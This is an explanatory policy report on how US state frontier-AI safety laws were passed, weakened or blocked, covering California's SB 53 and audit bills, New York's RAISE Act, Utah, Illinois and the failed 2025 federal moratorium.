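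SB 53 also imposes fewer duties on young companies. SB 1047 would have imposed all of its duties on a start-up that spends $150 million on training a model but earns only $50 million a year. Under SB 53, the start-up must publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and refrain from misleading the public about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't need a safety framework. Even these duties are hard to enforce against such a company, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

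The change to penalties is harder to judge, because SB 53 punishes serious violations much less than SB 1047 would have and minor ones more. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. But the attorney general can now seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident, even if nobody has been hurt.

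SB 53 kept SB 1047's basic idea of a public safety plan, along with incident reporting, some whistleblower protection and the plan for CalCompute. It also added duties. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use a powerful model in its own research long before it sells access to anyone. The public can also report incidents to the same office.

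Two of the additions concern local and federal government. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

The veto delayed a frontier AI law by exactly one year, from September 29, 2024, when CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) dates the veto, until California enacted SB 53. The delay varied by duty. SB 1047 had no urgency clause, so it would have taken effect on January 1, 2025. Requirements for safety plans and incident reports therefore came a year later, in a weaker form, when SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The main penalties were not delayed, because SB 1047's would have started that same day. California still has no compulsory audits,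 shutdown duty or limit on release.

### SB 53 in force

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models but knows much less about incidents. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized account of incidents until January 2027, when the attorney general's first account of whistleblower reports is also due. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of publicly known reports means that there have been few incidents, that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are failing to report.

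The law probably changed the leading companies' behavior less than a list of its duties suggests. According to its own findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also meet the duty to report on a new model with the "system card" or "model card" it publishes at release, if the card contains the required information. The main change for these companies is that the state can now penalize them for breaking a commitment they could previously abandon at will. Companies that had published little have more to do to comply.

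One criticism of SB 53 is that a company can comply with a cursory framework, and the wording supports this. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a statement that the developer consults outside experts where its safety team considers this useful would describe an approach but be almost impossible to violate.

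The penalties make the problem worse because a developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing before every release risks a penalty if it allows only one week, but it would risk very little by promising "appropriate" testing. A lawyer protecting the company will therefore advise it to promise less.

Some provisions limit this. A large developer must publish its reasons within 30 days if it materially changes its framework, so it can't quietly replace a detailed plan with a vague one. The developer also must not make materially misleading statements about how it follows the framework. Its report on each new model has to summarize the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, so journalists and rival companies can compare reports. These rules mostly affect companies that have already made specific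 promises, and do little about a framework that was vague from the beginning.

Correcting such weaknesses will take another bill. Even changing the computing threshold, which an agency could have updated by regulation under SB 1047, now requires legislation. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year but cannot make them.

### Did the 2026 audit laws restore what was lost?

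On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. They address one of the largest differences between SB 1047 and SB 53, but neither of the new bills requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a status for trusted assessors, called independent verification organizations. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider an assessor's expertise, cybersecurity and conflicts of interest. An assessor may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each designated organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods.

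The law states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire such an organization or undergo an audit. The main incentive to do so is that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer might pay for an audit to help defend itself later, but the incentive is probably weak for a company that expects few lawsuits or worries about what the auditor will find.

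AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Under its final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. They may not evaluate their own work, and they must tell the client which matters they failed to assess and where they lacked access. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. AB 1405 leaves any requirement that companies hire an auditor to other laws.

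SB 813 and AB 1405 both changed before they reached Newsom. The version of SB 813 described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, much as SB 1047 had lost its Frontier Model Division two years earlier. AB 1405 stalled for a year. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the bill was held in committee on August 29, 2025. By the time it passed, its start date had moved from 2027 to 2029. An early draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final law bars this only during the audit.

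McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents SB 813 as proof that California is leading on safety while Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes Newsom calling for "sustained action from every level of government." CIO Dive points out that companies could already seek independent testing. The new laws should make such testing more trustworthy, but it remains voluntary.

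The two laws therefore restored part of the system for auditing but did not require audits. SB 1047's compulsory audits would have begun in 2026, two years before the deadline for SB 813's criteria and three years before the registry has to open. A common objection to compulsory audits is that few qualified auditors exist and nobody agrees on what they should check. If the agency does its work well, a future legislature could answer that objection and require audits in a short bill. Illinois instead made audits compulsory first, in its 2026 law.

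### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature often holds a bill for months before sending it to the governor, which leaves time to negotiate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December. In a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized the bill for "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and said that the legislature had agreed to changes. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026.

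The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the agreed amendment, repeals the whole article that the June bill had created and replaces it with a new one.

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations; safety plans only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
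| Limit on release | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release without a current disclosure statement and payment toward the supervising office's costs |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
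| Supervision | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can still sue |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law, which would have been in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Like SB 1047, the June bill would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended law still sets a condition on release, but the condition is now that a large developer file a statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and renew it every two years. The law does not direct the office to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

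The June bill may also have required audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit, with a published summary, among the duties in the law that Hochul signed. However, the legislature had revised the bill more than once, so the article could easily be describing an earlier version. The replacement text does not require an audit. If the article is right, Hochul's changes removed the audit requirement in New York, the same protection that Newsom's veto had blocked in California.

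Much of the new text comes from California's law. Both states require safety frameworks that cover the same ten topics, and Morrison Foerster, another law firm, calls the requirements identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks only how the developer "approaches" it. A company that wrote one vague sentence about outside testing would have a harder time defending it in New York. Since most developers will probably publish a single framework for both states, New York's wording could raise the standard in California too, starting in 2027.

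The amended law goes further than SB 53 in other ways. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although it uses the same narrow definition of an incident. Penalties for later violations can be three times as high as for the first. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers will send their safety reports to the new office rather than the attorney general. Large developers will fund that office, which makes it less dependent on the state budget. However, the New York law has no whistleblower protections like California's.

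The office's power to make rules may turn out to be the biggest difference. It can consider additional reporting and publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The legislature and the governor would not have to approve each one, so New York can strengthen some duties without returning to the veto points that weakened the June bill. The office could not bring back everything, because its authority mainly concerns information. A rule banning the release of dangerous models would probably exceed that authority. Hochul can also influence the office, since it reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints.

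Lawyers disagree on how similar the two states' laws have become. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected them to have largely converged on one framework, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of New York's provisions a marked departure from California's. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can reuse most of its published documents but will have to build a faster process for reporting incidents and deal with a new supervisor.

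Newsom's veto may also have affected New York's law indirectly. When Hochul negotiated, she could draw on SB 53, which another Democratic governor had signed and developers were already preparing to follow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had presented the law as a blueprint for other states. If he had signed SB 1047 in 2024, Hochul would have had a stricter example, and the June bill would have looked less unusual. She might still have demanded changes, but she could not have justified them by pointing to a weaker law in California.

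### Diluted laws or laws that could last?

One reading of these events is that the governors weakened the limits on AI developers. The evidence is strongest in New York. Majorities in both chambers had passed the June bill, and if Hochul had signed it without conditions, its limit on release and its larger penalties would have taken effect in March 2026 unless a lawsuit blocked them. Her conditions for signing removed those provisions and delayed the rest of the law by about nine months.

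In California, Wiener wrote the weaker bill, SB 53, himself, so the case that the threat of a veto weakened it depends on what he would have written for a more willing governor. SB 1047 is fairly good evidence of this, because he had gotten it through the legislature only a year earlier. But it doesn't show how much he needed to concede, and Newsom might have signed a stronger bill than SB 53. The 2026 audit laws don't settle this, since neither made audits compulsory, which would have tested how much Newsom would accept.

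The other reading is that the governors' consent made durable laws possible. Consent was plainly necessary for any law in California, where an override was not a realistic prospect. Without a bill that Newsom would sign, the state would have gone another year without a law. SB 53 gave supporters of SB 1047 less than the vetoed bill would have, but by bargaining they gained duties that were entirely absent from California law in early 2025.

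It is harder to establish whether the laws will last, because SB 53 has been in force for only nine months and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Some signs are encouraging. Newsom has a personal stake in defending a law he promoted as a blueprint, New York copied most of its text, and California's legislature added to the state's approach in 2026 instead of repealing it. Similar rules in two large states also make it harder to complain that every state demands something different.

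But these signs don't show that the concessions made the laws last. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, he would have had a stake in defending that law too, and New York might have copied it. A stricter law might have prompted more lawsuits and a stronger push for federal preemption, or it might have survived both. We can't test this because no state had a stricter law in force for long enough to compare.

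Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any later bill that repeals SB 53 or requires audits.

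## Committees, chambers and governors in other states

The frontier AI bills in California and New York reached a governor, who had to sign or veto them in public. Many state bills fail much earlier. In 2026, a Utah Republican introduced HB 286, which closely resembled SB 53, but neither chamber held a floor vote on it. Illinois enacted a stricter bill that summer with little resistance.

### Stopping a bill without a vote

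Gatekeeping is the power to stop a bill by never bringing it to a vote. Committee chairs have this power, and so do the leaders who decide which bills reach the floor. Wicks used it as a committee chair on SB 933 in California.

A governor vetoes a bill on a known date, normally with a written explanation, after votes in two chambers have shown how many members supported it. A gatekeeper can stop a bill by not acting on it. Any reasons given often come later, in remarks to reporters, and it can be hard to tell whose decision it was because several people may each have been able to bring the bill up.

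The missing vote also makes it harder to judge whether a majority wanted the bill, which is the first condition for blocking. A leader who holds a bill may be overruling most of the chamber, or may be sparing colleagues from having to oppose a popular bill that lacked the votes. The record looks the same either way. For HB 286, PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a copy of the legislature's action log, lists the House's decision to hold the bill with zero votes in favor and zero against.

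### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, is a state representative who used to work at Google. WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) reproduces the version that a House committee approved. That version put most of its duties on developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had yearly revenue of at least $500 million. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan covering the same ten topics as California's frameworks and, as New York requires, describe "in detail" how they dealt with each. Before releasing a new model, they would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. They would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement or a public safety agency about one that posed an imminent risk of death or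 serious injury. The maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill did not limit releases or require audits.

In some respects HB 286 went further than SB 53. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users, and was likely to attract minors, would have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have counted the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident even if nobody had been hurt, avoiding one of the gaps in California's law. It would also have protected whistleblowers in any job at a frontier developer. But SB 53 already applied to the same companies, so apart from the child protection plans, HB 286 would probably have required little more of them.

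The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee heard the bill on January 27 and approved it 8 to 0, with two members absent, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). Fiefia sits on the committee and voted for the bill. Two of the speakers from the public opposed it, one from TechNet, a technology industry group, and one from the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank.

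On February 5, the House "circled" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it without losing its place on the calendar. The majority leader, Casey Snider, made the motion, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). PRIA's log shows that the bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 3. On March 6, the last day of the session, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that would have made it law, and filed it.

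The log records no Senate action on the bill. The bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, also leaves every Senate stage blank and puts the bill in the House's file for bills that did not pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), however, reports that the bill died in the Utah Senate. It may have confused the bill with another of Fiefia's, HB 438 on chatbots, which did reach the Senate. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that senators rejected that bill on March 5, by 15 votes to 12.

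Fiefia does not appear to have withdrawn HB 286, since the bill's log records no withdrawal. The House struck the enacting clauses of HB 286 and HB 438 on the same day, after the Senate had voted HB 438 down, so this appears to be the routine way to close a failed bill rather than a sign that the sponsor gave up. HB 286 died in the House because nobody brought it back from the calendar.

### Did the White House letter stop the bill?

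The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it calls "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the memo, says it went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The memo gives no legal argument and asks for no changes.

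The letter cannot have caused the House to circle the bill, because the log dates Snider's motion to February 5, a week before the letter. Utah Public Radio gives the opposite order, saying that the White House sent its statement days before the motion. White House pressure could still have played a part. Axios reported on February 15 that officials had spent the past two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so their first conversations may have come before the motion. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) quotes Fiefia as saying that the memo was not a "huge shocker," because he had already heard the administration's concerns. These accounts describe pressure on Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, but none describes pressure on Snider or the Speaker, Mike Schultz, before February 5.

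Circling a bill isn't unusual. The Senate circled HB 438 on March 4 and took it up the next day. HB 286, however, stayed on hold for almost four weeks, which needs explaining. A missing cost estimate was not the reason, since the estimate for the committee's version became public on February 4, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

Schultz's remarks are the best evidence that the administration's opposition mattered. In Cabrera (2026), *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, he says he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states writing national security matters into their laws. Melissa McKay, a Utah child safety advocate who had testified for the bill, told Axios in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo created enough confusion to "doom" it. Fiefia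 also blames the memo. Both had reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that legislators disliked the bill.

Utah's leaders also had their own objections. Schultz told the Deseret News (2026) on March 2 that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time. Cullimore said it regulated a widely applicable technology, whereas Utah had so far regulated particular products. He had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, so he may well have thought this before he heard from Washington. But both men spoke after the letter arrived, so their remarks don't show what they would have done without it.

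HB 438 had the same sponsor as HB 286, came up in the same session and also put duties on AI companies, but it concerned chatbots rather than frontier models, and the White House memo did not mention it. House leaders backed it, and it passed the House by 68 votes to 1, so Schultz had no general objection to AI bills or to Fiefia. Something specific to HB 286 kept it off the floor, either the administration's opposition or the bill's focus on frontier developers. The two explanations can't be fully separated, since the administration objected to the bill partly because of that focus.

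HB 438's defeat also weakens the claim that the White House stopped Utah from passing a law. The Senate rejected that chatbot bill even though the majority leader had cosponsored it, and HB 286 would have reached the Senate with Cullimore opposed. Governor Spencer Cox might have been more receptive, since KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that regulation "should be left to the states," but the bill had to pass the Senate first. House leaders refused to let HB 286 proceed, and federal pressure probably strengthened their refusal. But the only evidence of majority support is a committee vote, and it is doubtful that the bill would have become law without that pressure.

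The administration's approach also differed from a governor's veto threat. Newsom and Hochul had shown legislators what they might accept, which gave the sponsors something to bargain over. A source told Axios that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy the White House official he was dealing with. Fiefia therefore had no reason to weaken the bill, and Utah got no frontier law.

Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills, according to Axios. In a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published that month, state lawmakers offered to work with the administration on consistent rules but said that its attempts to halt bills went beyond coordination. AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) reports that AI bills in Republican-controlled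 Louisiana and Missouri also stalled because of the administration's resistance.

### Illinois passes a stricter bill

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modeled largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It therefore resembled the bill that had just failed in Utah, but required more of developers.

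| Subject | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue that triggers the main duties | At least $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Recorded support | 8–0 in a House committee | 52–5 in the Senate; also passed the House |
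| Outcome | Died in the House in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The bill won support from both parties in the Illinois Senate vote of May 22, reported in *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). Democrats hold 40 of the chamber's 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for it. Before the bill reached him, Pritzker said he would sign it. Dougherty (2026) describes lawmakers and advocates gathered around him at the signing.

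Illinois had as many places to stop a bill as Utah, but nobody who could stop SB 315 wanted to. The White House also had less influence in Illinois than in Utah, because Illinois's Democratic leaders had little to fear from angering a Republican president. The Springfield Business Journal quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, but that many of them were "captive to special interests."

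Party control doesn't fully explain the result, because Democrats also controlled California when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Pritzker had an advantage that Newsom lacked in 2024, because two large states had already adopted most of the bill's rules and developers were preparing the documents that Illinois would require. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market. As more states adopt the same rules, companies gain less by fighting the next bill, unless it adds new requirements.

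Illinois's main addition was the audit requirement, and its delayed start may have made it easier to accept. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure statements to the state and the whistleblower rules apply from January 1, 2027, while the duties to adopt a safety framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028. Opponents of the audits can therefore seek repeal in Springfield or preemption in Washington before any company has to hire an auditor.

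### Who pays the auditor

Illinois requires each developer above the revenue threshold to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) note that neither California's nor New York's law has a comparable requirement. Like SB 53's, the Illinois threshold is based on revenue in the preceding year, so it excludes start-ups that earn little.

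Morrison Foerster calls these "safety audits" in its summary, which may overstate what they cover. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require. A vague framework leaves the auditor little to check, so a developer could pass with a dangerous model. Mandatory audits may also give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

A common objection to this arrangement is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire another one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The problem could be worse in AI than in most industries because only a handful of companies train models this large and earn this much. An auditor that offends one of them could lose a large share of its possible business.

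Defenders can point out that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under detailed standards, and a regulator can bar them from the profession. AI auditing has little of this so far. California's new audit laws may supply some of it, but the state's registry of auditors doesn't have to open until January 2029, a year after Illinois's audits begin.

Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself, or by collecting a fee from developers and paying the auditors from it. New York already charges large developers to fund the office that supervises them, and a company that finds the office too strict cannot pay a more lenient one instead. The objection is a good reason to change how developers choose and pay auditors, but a weaker reason to drop audits, because without them the public would have only the developer's own account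 of whether it had kept its promises.

### Virginia and Connecticut: bills about AI in general

Although neither began as a frontier bill, Virginia's HB 2094 and Connecticut's AI legislation are useful comparisons because they show how governors and legislative leaders dealt with AI rules that reached far more businesses than frontier bills do.

Virginia's HB 2094 covered "high-risk" AI systems that make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending or health care. As Levi and Ridgway explain in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (2025), it would have required companies that create and deploy such systems to guard against unlawful discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) quotes his complaint about a "burdensome" framework and notes that the bill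 had passed both chambers only narrowly. An override needed two thirds of each chamber, so the Democratic majorities had no realistic chance of overriding the veto.

Youngkin's main concern was the cost to start-ups and small businesses. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the total cost of compliance for AI developers at nearly $30 million. This objection was stronger against HB 2094 than against SB 1047, which exempted almost every small company. Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 even though observers considered it friendlier to business than Colorado's AI law, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025).

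Youngkin's veto meets the conditions for blocking as clearly as Newsom's did, but his departure did not lead to a wave of AI laws. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him in January 2026, giving Democrats control of the governorship and both chambers. Pluribus News reports in *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* that Democratic legislators tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in that year's session, partly because they feared losing federal broadband money. The legislature that had sent Youngkin an AI bill was now stopping AI bills itself. The legislators' fear of losing the money also suggests that federal pressure could work on Democrats, who had no reason to protect Trump's agenda.

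Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in Connecticut when the state Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025. Governor Ned Lamont opposed the bills because he feared they would hold back the industry in his state, and both times the House let the bill die without a vote. Formally, the House blocked both bills and Lamont vetoed neither. But House leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill he was likely to reject, and holding it spared him a public fight with his own party.

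Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont finally signed an AI bill, SB 5, in 2026, even though industry representatives had asked him to veto it. The duties that SB 5 shares with the state's earlier bills were therefore delayed, although they had appeared blocked at the end of 2025.

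## How Congress rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They first put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill that the House passed in May, but the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1. In November they tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in December without a vote. During those months, California legislators were writing SB 53 and New York's governor was negotiating over the RAISE Act, so either attempt could have made both laws unenforceable before they took effect.

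### Why Republicans chose a budget bill

Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025. An ordinary bill needed 60 votes to end a filibuster, so a moratorium would have needed support from at least seven members of the Democratic caucus. A reconciliation bill needed only 50 votes plus the vice president's. That year's reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans, and few Republicans would have voted against the bill because of one clause on AI.

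But reconciliation gives opponents two ways to remove a clause. The first is the Byrd Rule, which lets any senator object that the clause has no real budgetary purpose. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the Senate's rules. Unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, a successful objection removes the clause and the rest of the bill proceeds.

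Senators can also offer amendments in a "vote-a-rama," a long series of votes at the end of debate. Deleting a clause takes only a majority, but adding one can require 60 votes to waive a budget rule. The Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript, shows that on the night of the AI vote 54 senators supported a larger tax deduction for teachers, which would also have covered parents who teach at home. The amendment failed because it broke such a rule and fell short of 60 votes.

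Deleting the moratorium would therefore take 51 votes. If every Democrat voted to delete it, four Republicans would have to join them, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). With only three, the vote would be 50–50, and the amendment would fail unless the vice president voted for it.

### The House passes a ten-year ban

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on Sunday, May 11. The committee approved it early that Wednesday, after an amendment to remove the moratorium failed, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The moratorium clause, quoted by the Center for American Progress, covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems." A later Senate text defined that last term to include statistical processes whose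 scores materially influence human decisions, which would cover ordinary credit scores.

The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them until 2035. Hung objects that it would have applied even to state laws that did not conflict with any federal rule.

IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes two ways Republicans narrowed the text before the floor vote. They limited it to AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, partly so that states could still prosecute people over child sexual abuse material. Neither change would have protected a frontier AI law from the moratorium, because every large developer does business across state lines, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties.

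Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium before the House voted, but the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may consider, defeated her attempt. The full House never voted on the moratorium by itself as a result. Legislative leaders in Connecticut and Utah used the same kind of gatekeeping power against bills that regulated AI, whereas in Congress it protected a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

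The House passed the whole bill on the morning of May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present," so one changed vote would have defeated it. No Democrat supported the bill and two Republicans opposed it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), which lists the vote under the previous day's sitting.

### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

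A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws would have been easy to challenge under the Byrd Rule because it neither spends nor raises federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban before anyone could object. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explains that he made the moratorium a condition of grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, so a state that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The program already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would have added $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure.

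The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted this approach on June 21, which meant the provision would not need 60 votes, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). She then reopened the question because Cruz and the Democrats disagreed about how much money a state could lose. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake, while Democrats feared that states could lose funding from the whole program. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced her second ruling, which allowed the moratorium if its conditions applied only to the new money.

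Split equally among the 50 states, the new money would come to $10 million each and the existing program to about $850 million each. A state that cared about its AI laws could probably do without $10 million, but very few could give up $850 million.

The drafting helps explain why the dispute continued after the second ruling. The last version of the text, printed in full in the Congressional Record, let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded to" a state that had accepted some of the new money and then enforced an AI law. It did not limit this power to the new funds. On a strict reading, a state that accepted $10 million would also have put its older grants at risk. A court might have read the clause more narrowly because a related condition applied only to the new money, but a governor would have had to decide whether to accept the money before any court ruled.

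Even on the strict reading, a state could avoid the moratorium by turning down the new broadband money. The House had written a prohibition, but the Senate's rules had turned it into a condition on funding. This mattered for frontier developers because California and New York were the states most likely to refuse the money. The moratorium might have mainly bound states that needed the money and had no plans to regulate frontier AI.

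Cruz's solution to the Byrd Rule, linking the moratorium to broadband funding, also created a new reason to oppose it. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans objected because it put popular internet grants at risk, which the House version had not done. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* reports that John Cornyn, the other Republican senator from Texas, was among those who doubted the moratorium would pass even with the link to broadband.

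### One national market or 50 sets of rules

The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and its backers included two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported it, his spokesman said, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

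Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that AI companies serve a national market. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so a single strict state can set the terms for customers everywhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in a Lawfare article that IAPP quotes, argued that costly and conflicting state rules would weaken American companies in their competition with China.

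Supporters often say the patchwork includes more than 1,000 AI-related measures, a figure that Thierer repeats in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Most of these were bills, and most bills fail. The Markup cites Stanford researchers who counted 131 AI regulations enacted in 43 states since 2016. No state yet had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so for the largest developers the moratorium was mainly protection against future laws. California, New York and Illinois later passed fairly similar laws, which weakens the prediction of conflicting rules, although Illinois's audits show that states can still add expensive duties.

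The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow companies down, which supporters asserted more often than they measured. Complying with SB 53 has probably cost the leading developers little, since most had already published safety frameworks. A strict liability law in a large state could have cost them much more.

Opponents talked mostly about people whom state laws already protected. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide and is suing its maker, wrote that a moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability." Musicians in Nashville wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Utah wanted to enforce its laws on deepfakes and identity theft, according to Deseret News' *Senate rescinds AI ban* (2025).

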